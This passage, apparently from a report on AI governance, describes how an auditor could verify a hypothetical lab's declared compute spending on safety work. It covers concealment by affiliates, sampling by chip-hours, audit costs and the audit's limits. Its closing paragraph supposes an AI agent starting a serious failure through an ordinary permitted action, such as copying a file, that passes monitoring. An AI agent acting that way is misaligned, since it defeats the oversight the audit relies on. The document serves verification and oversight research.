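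Splitting a large training run into a thousand small jobs wouldn't help Larch hide it. The auditor draws jobs in proportion to their chip-hours, so the chance of drawing some part of the run stays the same.

Larch might have more success hiding work outside the list, for example by having a sister company rent the chips. The auditor can ask cloud companies about both Larch and its affiliates. As Baker and colleagues suggest, it can also interview engineers, who may know things that contradict what managers declared. When the evidence is unclear, they suggest first asking for an explanation and then investigating that part of the company more closely.

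The auditor should also test its own methods. With one senior manager's permission, it could secretly run a few jobs that aren't on Larch's list and see whether its own staff notice the extra hours. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) similarly used known training runs to check a system for detecting hidden work. The runs exposed some of the system's failures but not all.

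These checks would make cheating difficult, and a company that cheated would need many people to keep quiet. They would not catch a company that falsified every record and persuaded all its staff to lie.

### What would it cost?

The rating in step 4 probably takes the most skilled labour. If two raters each spend an hour on each of the 500 jobs, the rating takes 1,000 hours, or about 25 working weeks for one person. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many jobs, so cutting it from 5 percentage points to 2.5 would mean rating 800 of Larch's safety jobs instead of 200. Larch's audit doesn't need that precision, because the share is clearly below 15 percent either way. The extra work might be worthwhile if the best estimate were 14 percent.

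The five requests for chips use 240,000 H100-hours. At $1.95 an hour, Epoch AI's central estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, that comes to about $470,000. But the safety team gets useful experiments from those hours, so most of the money isn't really an audit cost.

Keeping the records is cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data that goes through a large model adds about 0.01 percent to the cost of running it. The bigger expense may be taking staff away from their other work to find documents and explain old jobs. Most of this should take less time after the first audit, once Larch labels its jobs and saves its test reports in a standard form.

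### What the audit can't settle

The auditor can establish that Larch ran a biology test on the right model at the right time, but not that the test was good. Baker and colleagues make the same point about international agreements. Even if a checker can prove that a model scored below some limit, somebody still has to work out whether the limit makes anyone safer. Extra sampling doesn't help, because, as the PCAOB warns, an auditor can examine every item and still miss a problem by using the wrong procedure.

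The auditor also can't say whether 15 percent would have been enough. Larch fell about 5 percentage points short of its promise, which is a good reason to distrust its next one. But a rival that promised 3 percent and delivered it would get a clean report, even though it might be more dangerous.

Rare failures are the hardest to catch. If Larch's employees ran 2 million agent jobs in the quarter, the 1 percent limit from step 3 would still allow 20,000 to go unmonitored. Better logs could reduce that number, but the auditor would also have to recognise a failure. A serious one might begin with an ordinary action, such as an agent copying a file it has permission to read. Even if that job were among the 300 sampled, the auditor would pass it because its monitor was working and its log was complete.
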